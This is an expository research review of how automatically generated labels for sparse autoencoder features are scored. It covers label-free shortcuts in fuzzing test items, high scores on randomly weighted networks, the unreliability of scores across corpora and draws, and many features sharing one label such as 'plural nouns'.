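3. It counts all the active tokens in each of these windows, including those too weak to be marked, takes the average and rounds it up to a whole number, $n$.
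4. It marks exactly $n$ tokens in each inactive snippet. A random number generator picks the positions, but the software resets it to the same starting point every time, so the marks fall in the same places.

Step 3 counts weak activations that step 2 leaves unmarked, so inactive snippets have more marks on average (3.6) than active snippets (1.9).

The documentation describes something different. Neuronpedia says that the software marks random tokens in inactive snippets "with the same proportion" as in active ones, and EleutherAI's original design used the average number of marked tokens rather than active tokens. Following that design would not have solved the problem. If half the active snippets have one mark and half have three, the average is two, so every inactive snippet gets two marks, and a rule that rejects every snippet with two marks is always right. To remove the clue, the software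 has to match the whole distribution of the number of marks per snippet.

### Counting the marks

Chen's main rule does this kind of counting. If $|M(x)|$ is the number of marks in snippet $x$, the rule gives the verdict

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}1\ (\text{active}) & \text{if } |M(x)|\neq n\\ 0\ (\text{inactive}) & \text{if } |M(x)|=n\end{cases}$$

Feature 24047 is a good example. Neuronpedia gives it two labels, "words related to actions or instructions" from GPT-3.5 Turbo and "occurrences of the verb 'do' and its variations in different contexts" from GPT-4o mini. In the stored run that Chen examined, every active snippet has one mark and every inactive snippet has two. The rule therefore accepts all 20 active snippets and rejects all five inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of

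$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{20}{20}+\tfrac{5}{5}\right)=1$$

It would give the same 25 verdicts if the label were "plural nouns" or if there were no label.

The rounding in step 3 can easily produce this pattern. If 19 of the 20 active snippets have one active token each and the last has a second, very weak one, the average is 21/20, or 1.05, which rounds up to 2. One extra faint activation in any of the 20 snippets is therefore enough to give every inactive snippet an extra mark.

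Before looking at the outcome, Chen decided to show the first run by Gemini 2.0 Flash that was typical in the model's accuracy, the rule's accuracy and the number of marks on inactive snippets, so Chen did not pick this run for its perfect result.

Across 500 randomly chosen features and 1,001 stored runs, the rule had an average balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that had read the labels averaged 0.838, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B at 0.812.

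Neuronpedia stores the models' verdicts but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code. Chen then ran the version of the code that Neuronpedia's server currently specifies on all 2,030 stored runs in the study. It produced the same marks as the reconstruction and put the items in the stored order every time. That order depends on $n$ and on the random number generator, so the matching order is good evidence for the marks on inactive snippets. It can't confirm the 30 per cent threshold for active snippets, because that threshold involves no randomness. It is also uncertain which version of the code Neuronpedia was using when it made the runs.

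### What the rule knows

The comparison is not entirely fair to the language models, because Chen gives the rule a number that a scorer doesn't have. This is the value of $n$, which the software calculates from the true activations of the active snippets. The result shows that the items contain enough information to answer almost perfectly without the label, but it doesn't show that a scorer could easily find that information.

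Chen therefore tried rules that do not need $n$. One finds the largest number of marks on any snippet in the run and accepts every snippet with fewer. Another accepts a snippet if its marks form a single unbroken span. Chen thought of both after seeing the first results, so they might have suited those features by luck. To rule this out, Chen fixed the rules and tested them on 500 new features from the same dictionary.

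| Rule or scorer | Needs $n$ | First 500 features | 500 held-out features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of marks differs from $n$ | Yes | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| Fewer marks than the run's largest number | No | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| Marks form one span | No | 0.924 | 0.913 |
| Language models with the label | No | 0.838 | 0.844 |

Both weaker rules still beat the language models on the new features. The largest-number rule uses the marks from a whole run, which is more than the five snippets a scorer gets at a time, but the one-span rule needs only one snippet.

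The largest-number rule loses accuracy when an active snippet has more than $n$ marks. Every inactive snippet then has fewer marks than the largest number, so the rule wrongly accepts them all and its balanced accuracy falls below 0.5. This happened in 126 of the 1,001 runs in the first set of features. If the rule scored about 0.475 on those runs and 0.967 on the rest, it would average the observed 0.905, so these failures can explain nearly all of its shortfall.

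There is less evidence from other models. For Gemma 2 2B, Chen found only 27 suitable runs, covering 12 features. These use windows of 127 tokens and average 19.9 marks on inactive snippets and 9.2 on active ones. The rule that knows $n$ scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. The largest-number rule scored 0.837, but with so few features, its lead over the language models could easily be chance. The one-span rule scored 0.730, below the language models.

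EleutherAI has since changed how its software cuts and marks snippets, but Chen found a new clue in the current version of delphi. The software marks the same position in every 32-token inactive snippet, but marks that position in only 4.3 per cent of active snippets. A rule based on that position alone scored 0.978 on items that Chen built with a copy of delphi's procedure. Detection avoids such clues because it shows the snippets without marks.

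### The position of the peak and OpenAI's top excerpts

Stored snippets contain a second clue, the position of the peak. A rule that accepts a snippet whenever its ninth token is marked scores 0.979 on the GPT-2 runs. The rule fails when the peak is elsewhere, as in one snippet for feature 4442, which Neuronpedia labels "references to daily newsletters". Its score is also higher because the marks on inactive snippets are in fixed positions. If those positions were drawn at random, the rule would score 0.880, which is not reliably better than the language models.

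The position of the peak matters even more for simulation. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all the others gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. Neuronpedia stores no simulation scores, so this doesn't affect any number on the site, but it would affect the results of any simulation test that used the stored snippets.

OpenAI's 2023 release has a different problem, which comes from the mix of top-activating and random excerpts. Chen took 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons and asked how well a prediction could do if it gave every token in an excerpt the same value, namely the neuron's true average activation there. Its correlation with the real activations is

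$$\eta=\frac{\text{SD}(m)}{\text{SD}(a)}$$

where SD is the standard deviation over all tokens, $a$ stands for the real activations, and $m$ for the same list with each activation replaced by its excerpt's average. The prediction contains no information about which token in an excerpt activates the neuron, yet it scored 0.288 on average. GPT-4's simulator, which had the labels, scored 0.160.

This is an upper limit, not a usable rule, because it requires the true averages. But most of that score can be reached using the order of the excerpts in OpenAI's files, which list the five top-activating excerpts first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 could not have used this rule because it did not see the order.

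A label that correctly describes the subject of the top excerpts deserves some credit for telling them apart from random text. The trouble is that a single correlation mixes this credit with credit for finding the right token. Chen separates the two:

$$r = r_b\,\eta h + r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-h^2)}$$

Here $r_b$ is the correlation between the excerpts' real and predicted averages, $r_w$ is the correlation within excerpts after subtracting each excerpt's average, and $h$ is $\eta$ computed on the predictions. The first term is the credit for ranking whole excerpts, and the second is for ranking tokens within an excerpt.

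The split can change how a comparison looks. Chen also scored the 400 neurons with Jev, a commercial model announced in September 2026. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, Jev answers questions by choosing an option, giving a rating or estimating a probability instead of writing text. Jev's average correlation was 0.197, which is 0.037 higher than GPT-4's, but 0.027 of that lead came from ranking whole excerpts. The lead disappeared when Chen used rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values.

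Mixing top and random excerpts also makes it harder to catch labels that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests whether a score falls, as it should, when researchers wrongly mark a concept as present in extra inputs. In two experiments on an image classifier, correlation fell in at least 99 per cent of cases when calculated over all the data, but in only about half when calculated over a mix of top and random inputs.

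### Do the scorers take the shortcut?

These results describe the test items. They do not show that the language models used any of the clues, and the models' lower scores are a reason to doubt that they relied on them much. Paulo and colleagues' earlier control is another reason, because their scorer averaged about 0.5 on fuzzing with randomly assigned labels. If it had been counting marks, the wrong labels would have made little difference to its score.

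Chen looked for direct signs of the shortcut in the stored verdicts. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted active snippets 24 percentage points less often when the centre token was unmarked than when it was marked. Gemini may have been using the position, or snippets with an unusual peak may be harder to judge. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference was only 4 points and could be due to chance, so the difficulty of the snippets probably doesn't explain all of Gemini's drop. A model that was counting marks would have accepted active snippets with $n$ marks less often, but neither model did.

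A stronger test is to remove the clue and see whether the score changes. Chen rebuilt the items so that each inactive snippet had the same marks as an active one of equal length. The highest score that any rule based only on marks can reach is

$$\text{BA}\le\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\text{TV}(P_+,P_-)\big)$$

where $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of marks on active and inactive snippets, and TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that never overlap. With matched marks the distance is zero or close to it, and the count and centre rules duly fell to 0.499 and 0.494.

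Chen reran Llama 3.1 70B on both versions. It scored 0.861 with the original marks, and matching the marks changed its score by only −0.001 (95 per cent interval −0.005 to 0.003). This is good evidence that Llama had not been using the marks as a shortcut. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash by then, so Chen used Gemma 3 27B instead. Gemma's score rose by 0.028, although the software couldn't read the format of a quarter of its answers.

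The matched test did not include wrong labels, so it can't show how much of Llama's 0.861 comes from the label. A scorer might do fairly well without using the label, by guessing which tokens in a snippet a feature would respond to.

The position clues in these snippets are a greater risk for models trained on them. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens were active in the stored snippets of 360 features, once with the labels and once without. On new features, the version trained without labels scored 0.438, which is 83 per cent of the 0.526 scored by the version trained with them. The version trained with labels fell to 0.193 on ordinary text with no position clue.

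### Do the clues change which features look best?

Many researchers use scores only to rank features or dictionaries. If the clues raise every score by about the same amount, the ranking will stay the same.

To test this, Chen used Jev to score 49 features on both the stored snippets and natural windows, which are passages cut from ordinary web text so that the peak can fall anywhere. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732. The stored-snippet scores correlated less closely, at 0.512, with how well the centre-token prediction did on each feature. By the criterion Chen set in advance, the position clue was present, but the test had not shown that it reordered the features.

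This is weak evidence that the order is safe. Chen planted a position clue in some features' windows to see whether the test would detect the damage. The test detected none in 200 attempts, but the clue had hardly changed the order, so there was little to detect. Nobody knows how large a real reordering would have to be for the test to detect it.

Jev's average score was also higher on the stored snippets (0.478) than on natural windows (0.331), and scores were lower on natural windows for 44 of the 49 features. The position clue did not explain the drop. For 43 of the features, Chen varied window length and peak position separately.

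| Position of the peak | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.462 | 0.380 |
| Random | 0.471 | 0.385 |

Moving the peak away from the centre had almost no effect, and the small effect it had was the opposite of what was expected. Jev scored higher because short windows contain fewer tokens to get wrong.

Chen also checked one published comparison. Paulo and colleagues had reported a typical fuzzing score of 0.76 for a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with 16,000. On items that Chen rebuilt for both dictionaries, the count rule did slightly worse on the larger one, so a scorer that followed the rule would have narrowed the published gap rather than created it. Matching the marks changed the gap between Llama's scores for the two dictionaries by only 0.004. But with or without matching, Llama scored the smaller dictionary slightly higher, by an amount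 that could be chance, so the experiment does not confirm that the larger dictionary scores higher.

### Real and shuffled labels on natural windows

The best evidence that labels matter comes from the natural windows. For each of the 49 features, Chen cut five 64-token windows around places where the feature was active, with the peak at a random position, and five from random places. Predicting activity at the centre token now scored 0.003, and the best of the 64 positions scored only 0.015.

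Chen then gave the scorer either the feature's own label or one that belonged to a different feature. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the right label did better for 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than the one behind the stored scores, reached 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

Most of Jev's correlation of 0.331 comes from ranking tokens within a window, which contributed 0.285. Telling active windows from random ones contributed 0.045. So labels from the same database do help a model find the tokens that activate a feature, even for a dictionary whose stored scores can be beaten by a rule that never reads the label. The correlation is still modest, and shuffled labels are a weak baseline, since almost any label with some connection to the feature should do better than one taken from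 another feature.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a harder control. It used artificial features that respond strongly to one kind of text and moderately to another, and paired each correct label with an otherwise identical one that swapped the strong and moderate cases. Counting a tie as half, the paper's own scoring method preferred the correct label 76 percentage points more often than a version of fuzzing did. Fuzzing can therefore have preferred the correct label at most 24 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Fuzzing checks only whether the marked tokens fit the label, so it isn't designed to catch an error about strength. A label can therefore beat a shuffled one easily and still be wrong about which text the feature responds to most strongly.

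### A reporting rule and four checks

Chen proposes that researchers publish every score beside the best score that a set of label-free rules, chosen in advance, achieves on the same items. If $S_G$ is that best score, $e$ is the real label and $\tilde e$ a shuffled one, the score of a scorer $f$ counts as evidence about the label only when

$$\text{score}(f;e) > S_G \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score}(f;\tilde e)\le S_G$$

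The stored GPT-2 runs fail the first condition, because 0.838 is lower than 0.969. Jev passes both conditions on the natural windows, where the real labels score 0.331, the best fixed position 0.015 and the shuffled labels 0.013.

The second condition is too strict. Llama 3.1 8B fails it on the same windows because its shuffled labels scored 0.019, which is 0.004 above the limit, even though its real labels scored ten times as much. A margin for sampling error would fix this. The rule's result also depends more on the test items than on the label. Llama 3.1 70B fails the first condition with the original marks but passes it with matched ones, even though the labels are identical and the score is almost the same. A stored score that fails the rule is uninformative, but the failure doesn't show that the label is wrong.

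Chen recommends four checks for anyone who builds or publishes such a test:

1. **Report the best label-free rule beside every score.** The rules need no language model, so this costs almost nothing.
2. **Cut windows at random positions, and include the beginning-of-sequence token.** This is a special token that GPT-2's SAE expects at the start of a text. When Chen left it out, the first real word took most of the SAE's activity, and the typical correlation with Neuronpedia's activations on the same snippets was 0.082 instead of 0.978.
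3. **Give inactive snippets the same distribution of marks as active ones.** Reusing the active snippets' marks, one for one, holds every rule based on marks to exactly 0.5.
4. **Report the part of a simulation score that comes from within each snippet.** This separates finding the right token from recognising the right kind of text.

The second and third checks require new test items, so Neuronpedia would have to rerun the scorers to apply them to its stored scores. None of the four checks would catch a label that is too broad, because that still requires near misses.

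## Scores on untrained models and under changed settings

Chen asked how well a rule could do without using the label. Another test keeps the labelling procedure the same but replaces the trained model with an untrained one. If high scores show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned, they should fall sharply when the model has learned nothing.

### Labels for networks with random weights

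Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Step 0:** the same model before any training.
- **Random, new embeddings:** random numbers replace every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
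- **Random, original embeddings:** the same, except that the model keeps its embeddings (the learned vectors that stand for each token at the input) and the matching weights at the output.
- **Control:** the trained model, but each token enters as a fresh random vector every time, so two occurrences of "dog" have nothing in common.

Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 random features per SAE and scored the labels, mostly by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores stayed close to chance. Detection scoring gave much the same result.

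Heap and colleagues show the overall scores only as curves, but they also give individual scores for two random features from each of eight layers of the largest model. The table below gives the average of these scores and the average entropy, which is 0 if all of a feature's activation falls on a single token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

| Version | Fuzzing, all 16 features | Fuzzing, last two layers | Entropy, last two layers |
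|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Random, original embeddings | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Random, new embeddings | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

With so few features, a difference of 0.02 is not meaningful, but the gap between the control and the other versions is far too large to be due to chance.

For the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer language models, and SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Their own results come from one family of models and one explainer.

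### How a random network can have features worth labelling

One feature in layer 24 of a fully random network activates on the word "vegetables". Its label describes this and scores 0.96, although the network has learned nothing.

The structure comes from the text. A given word enters the network as the same vector every time. Random layers scramble this vector, but they scramble it in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still find a direction for the word. The algebra is simple for a layer that only multiplies by a matrix. Suppose that the input $x$ is a mixture of a few columns of a matrix $D$, plus some noise $\varepsilon$:

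$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is a list of mostly zero entries that says which columns are present. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The list $z$ has not changed, so the output is still a mixture of a few directions, which are now the columns of $WD$. Experiments with small artificial networks suggest that nonlinear layers can also preserve this structure and may make it sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains the Pythia results.

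The control fits this account. It has trained weights but no consistent vectors for words, and its labels score at chance. High scores in this experiment therefore depended on consistent word vectors, not on trained weights.

The average score does not show how simple the random networks' features are. In the trained model, entropy rises from layer to layer as features respond to a wider range of tokens, but in the random networks it stays low, and the few features that respond to many tokens tend to have poor labels. Only the trained model has features that respond to many tokens and are also well explained. One, in layer 20, is active on parts of several celebrities' names, such as "Jolie" and the start of "Dunham", and its label about personal names scores 0.90. The trained model's lower scores in the last two layers may partly reflect such features, which are harder to describe than features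 that respond to a single word.

The result shows that a high average score can come from features that only register which word is present, and Heap and colleagues claim no more than this. It does not show that labels on trained models are false. Even the "vegetables" label is true, since the feature does respond to that word.

Some of the high scores are hard to explain even this way. Another feature of the fully random network has the label "Polite expressions of gratitude, commonly used in informal written communication", which scored 0.946. In all five examples printed with it, the feature is active on the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "parcourez". Clues in how the software marks its test snippets might explain such a score, but the experiment was not designed to detect them.

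### Random directions in a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In their "soft-frozen" version, each feature's decoder direction starts out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that starting direction throughout training. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features per SAE from up to 15 top examples each, then used the labels to sort 50 active snippets from 50 random inactive ones. Its accuracy averaged 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for a fully trained one.

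Korznikov and colleagues argue that directions held this close to random ones have almost no chance of matching real concepts. For Gemma 2 2B, the directions have $n = 2304$ dimensions and the dictionary has $M = 73{,}728$ features. The probability that a given concept's direction lies within the permitted distance $\tau = 0.8$ of any starting direction is at most

$$M e^{-n\tau^2/2} \approx 5 \times 10^{-316}$$

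But a useful feature does not need to match a concept that closely. A direction $v$ can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start $r$ and still lean towards a concept $u$ at right angles to it:

$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

This $v$ has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. A more basic problem is that learned encoder directions could explain the high score, because the labels describe when a feature is active. The encoder determines that, and in this SAE it was trained freely.

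The frozen-encoder version is a better test for labels because its encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder. About 30 per cent of these features scored above 0.7, so label scores do fall when the randomness affects what activates a feature. Even so, many random directions got a passable label. The label scores come from a single run. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgement of SAEs themselves.

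### Would the same feature get the same score twice?

The experiments with random networks and random directions concern validity, which is whether a score measures what people think it measures. Reliability is whether repeating the measurement gives the same result. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

Van der Ben and colleagues measured the reliability of label scores on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with about 250 features in most experiments. Gemini Flash graded every label by simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity measure. They then varied one setting at a time:

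- **Corpus:** the Pile and C4 (two large collections of general text), Wikipedia, or computer code.
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten snippets from each feature's 100 strongest.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original label or one of three paraphrases.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

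$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's scores across settings. Suppose three features get the scores below on one draw, and a second draw has two possible outcomes.

| Feature | Draw 1 | Draw 2, order kept | Draw 2, order changed |
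|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | **0.7** | **0.6** | **0.6** |

With two draws, the usual estimate of the ICC is $(B - W)/(B + W)$, where $B$ is twice the variance of the features' average scores and $W$ is the average variance of a feature's own two scores. If the order stays the same,

$$\frac{0.08 - 0.005}{0.08 + 0.005} = 0.88$$

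If the order changes,

$$\frac{0.02 - 0.045}{0.02 + 0.045} = -0.38$$

A negative estimate means that the features' averages differ by less than expected from random noise. The average score on the second draw is 0.6 in both cases, so these averages alone don't show the difference.

Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and one below 0.5 is poor. The table lists their results for Pythia first and Apertus second.

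| Setting varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection is the steadiest measure overall. Its scores barely change when someone rewords the label and stay fairly steady when a different model writes it, but its ICC is poor when the corpus or the draw changes. Fuzzing's ICC is poor in every row, including the one for wording, where the label's meaning stays the same.

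A feature's simulation score can change even when its label does not. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The simulation scores on those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while the detection score was 0.65 each time. Checking whether two labels agree therefore can't replace repeating the test.

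The tests themselves may cause much of this unreliability. Detection used only ten active and ten inactive snippets, so one changed verdict moves a score by 0.05. That is about the standard deviation of scores across features in the draw experiment, so a single verdict can move a feature past many others. Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, barely above chance, whereas Paulo and colleagues had reported a typical score of 0.76. A test can't rank labels consistently if nearly all of them score close to chance, so the finding that fuzzing is unreliable may not apply to versions that work better.

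Averaging over more draws would help. If $R$ is the reliability of one draw, and the errors on different draws are independent, the reliability of the average of $m$ draws is

$$R_m = \frac{mR}{1 + (m-1)R}$$

Detection would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75 on Pythia, and about 40 on Apertus.

### The ten best features

Researchers often use scores to choose a few features to study, so it matters whether the same ones come out on top each time. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features under different conditions, using the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either:

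$$J = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{|T_1 \cup T_2|}$$

They then divided $J$ by the value expected if both lists were random. For detection on Pythia, the overlap between two draws was 2.1 times chance. Two random lists of ten from 239 features share only about 0.4 features on average, so this is still less than one shared feature out of ten. On Apertus, detection's overlap was no better than chance. Simulation's overlap was slightly below chance on both models.

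Fuzzing had the most overlap between draws, at 6.2 times chance on Pythia and 4.5 times on Apertus, or two to three shared features out of ten. When only the wording of the label changed, about nine of the top ten features under detection stayed the same. A researcher who picks the ten "most interpretable" features from one draw is therefore mostly picking features that would not make the top ten on another.

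### Is the feature or the corpus responsible?

A score that changes with the corpus is not necessarily faulty, because a feature may be specific to one kind of text. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but reply that scores also disagree between the Pile and C4, which are similar enough that specialisation should matter little. The Pile is a mixture of many kinds of text, however, which weakens this reply. The overlap they report for the pair, 0.68 times chance, is also identical to their figure for all the corpora on Pythia, so it may not describe the pair.

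The draws answer the objection better because they all come from one corpus, so specialisation to a different kind of text can't explain why the scores change. Detection's top ten changed less between corpora than between draws. On Apertus, about four of the ten stayed the same across corpora. One possible reason for the difference is that the corpus experiment used each feature's ten strongest snippets instead of a random ten from the top hundred.

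The choice of corpus can change what a feature seems to mean. Gemini Flash labelled one Pythia feature as bacterial species when given examples from the Pile, and as computer viruses when given examples from code. Both labels had fairly high simulation scores (0.87 and 0.79). The feature probably covers both biological and computer infection, and each label describes the sense that appeared in its corpus.

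Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) warned about this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before automatic labelling became common. They took neurons from the last layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, and read the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly in four corpora. In text from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

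Random directions produced the same illusion. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82 per cent of those for random directions, but in only 14 per cent of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together and each corpus in its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble one another and to differ from one corpus to the next.

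They also found evidence of what they call dataset-level concepts, directions that have a consistent meaning within one corpus but not outside it. This supports the objection that features can be specific to one kind of text. A label for such a direction can be accurate only if it names the corpus. Their experiments used whole sentences and neurons, so the size of the effect may differ for SAE features. But they warned against relying on the top examples from a single corpus, which is how explainers usually work, and their advice to check an interpretation on several corpora applies equally well to labels.

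### What a stored score can be compared with

Comparing individual features' scores across test runs is unreliable, even if the runs used the same method. Averages can be more dependable because errors that affect features separately tend to cancel out. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, although the features' ranking kept changing.

Averaging doesn't help when a setting shifts all the scores together. Across five draws, the average simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. The draws ranked in the same order on Apertus, where the average ranged from −0.13 to 0.46, which suggests that something about the selections raised or lowered scores for all features.

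Changing the settings can shift scores by as much as the differences researchers want to measure. Three SAE architectures on Pythia had average detection scores between 0.66 and 0.68, while changing the corpus moved the average for one of them between 0.66 and 0.69. Of the variance that van der Ben and colleagues attributed to either settings or architecture, architecture never accounted for more than 15 per cent. The exact share depends on which corpora and architectures they chose, and including computer code probably made the corpus effect larger. Still, when two papers used different corpora, draws or explainers, a difference in their scores is weak evidence of whose SAE is better.

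They recommend that researchers report the corpus, the number of examples and how they chose them, the number of draws, the explainer's version, and at least one measure of stability. They treat an ICC below 0.5, or a top-ten overlap less than twice what chance would give, as a reason for caution. To interpret a high average, a reader also needs the score that the same procedure gives on a random version of the model, as Heap and colleagues propose.

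A single score in a public database usually comes with none of this. On Neuronpedia, for example, changing two verdicts on inactive snippets could reverse the order of the GPT-2 small labels that score 89 and 75.

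## One label, "plural nouns", on 101 features

A label can be accurate and have a dependable score without identifying which feature it belongs to. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The most common one, "plural nouns", was on 101 features, and 593 features (82.1 per cent) shared a label with at least one other.

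The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M carry out a few specific tasks.

### How far a label narrows the search

McCann's term for label sharing is "descriptive collision". If $E(f)$ is the label of feature $f$, the features that share it form the set

$$C_E(f) = \{\, g : E(g) = E(f) \,\}$$

McCann then measures, in bits, how much a label reveals about which feature is meant. One bit halves the number of candidates, so picking one feature out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If $n_a$ features have the label $a$, a reader who knows the label still needs another $\log_2 n_a$. On average, the labels therefore supply

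$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Suppose four features are labelled "plural nouns", "plural nouns", "she" and "he". Identifying one of them takes 2 bits. The labels "she" and "he" each identify a single feature, but "plural nouns" leaves 1 bit unresolved, so the label supplies 1.5 bits on average across the four features.

For the 722 features, $\log_2 722$ is 9.50 and the sum is 2.85, so the labels supply 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed, or 70 per cent. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to about seven remaining candidates ($2^{2.85}$).

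Few features are close to that average. Of the 722 features, 129 have a label that no other feature shares, and 101 are labeled "plural nouns". That label contributes $\frac{101}{722}\log_2 101 = 0.93$ bits, a third of the remaining ambiguity. McCann also gives an average of 3.07 features per label, but this counts "plural nouns" only once. If we pick a feature at random, its label applies to more than 20 features on average.

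McCann lists 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, a total of 746 after removing one duplicate, but analyses only 722 without explaining why. The share of features with a repeated label could be from 79 to 86 per cent, depending on the labels of the other 24, so the discrepancy matters little.

### Why these labels repeat

The way Marks and colleagues chose the features matters much more. They wanted to know how a model makes a verb agree with its subject, so they gave it pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each prompt $x$ they computed $m(x)$, the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They then estimated how much $m$ would change if a feature's activation on the first prompt, $a$, took the value it has on the second:

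$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The researchers labelled by hand the features with the largest effects, which make up a circuit. They did this for four sentence structures in each model. The circuits for subjects followed by a relative clause and subjects followed by a prepositional phrase share over 85 per cent of their features. Other labelled features came from a classifier of biographies and from behaviours that the researchers' software had found.

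A search for features that react when "teacher" becomes "teachers" will find many that respond to plural nouns. Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels concern singular or plural forms, and they cover 307 features, or 43 per cent of the collection. So the figure of 82.1 per cent is a poor guide to how often labels would repeat in a random sample from a dictionary.

The labels are also very short, averaging three words. They are mainly used for plotting circuits, according to the project's code repository, *Sparse Feature Circuits* by saprmarks. A long label would not fit in a diagram. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) shows that shorter labels repeat more often. When each of 512 units in an image classifier got a label with a single concept, 42 per cent of the concepts appeared only once. With three concepts per label, 97 per cent of the labels were unique. A longer label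 isn't necessarily more accurate, but a limit of one concept will produce repeats even if the units differ.

The experts noticed differences between features with the same label. They could add a note to each feature, and their notes on "plural nouns" features include "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "multiple languages". McCann's count uses only the labels. McCann reasonably objects that automatic methods which keep a single short label cannot record such qualifications.

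### When sharing is harmless

A feature's address identifies it, so shared labels cause problems only when someone uses the label alone, such as in a search or a paper.

Features with the same label may also do much the same job in different layers. A model passes information forward from layer to layer, so the dictionaries for several layers can each have a feature for the same information. Of the 106 labels that appear more than once, 60 occur in at least two layers. McCann argues that features sharing a label across layers must be distinct because each dictionary covers only one layer, but accepts that some repeats may be harmless because layers pass information forward.

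The other 46 labels repeat only within one layer. Ten features are labeled "she" and nine "he", each group at a single site (one component of one layer). McCann writes that the "plural nouns" features span 18 layers, but a table in the paper lists 18 sites, which could mean fewer layers. If the table is right, each site has between five and six "plural nouns" features on average, so even a reader who knows the site can't always tell which feature the label refers to.

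Whether that matters depends on the task. Marks and colleagues trained a Pythia classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to the profession and switched them off. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. They inspected each feature's examples and its effect on the output, but a shared label would hardly matter for this task. If ten features were all labelled "she", a researcher could switch off all ten.

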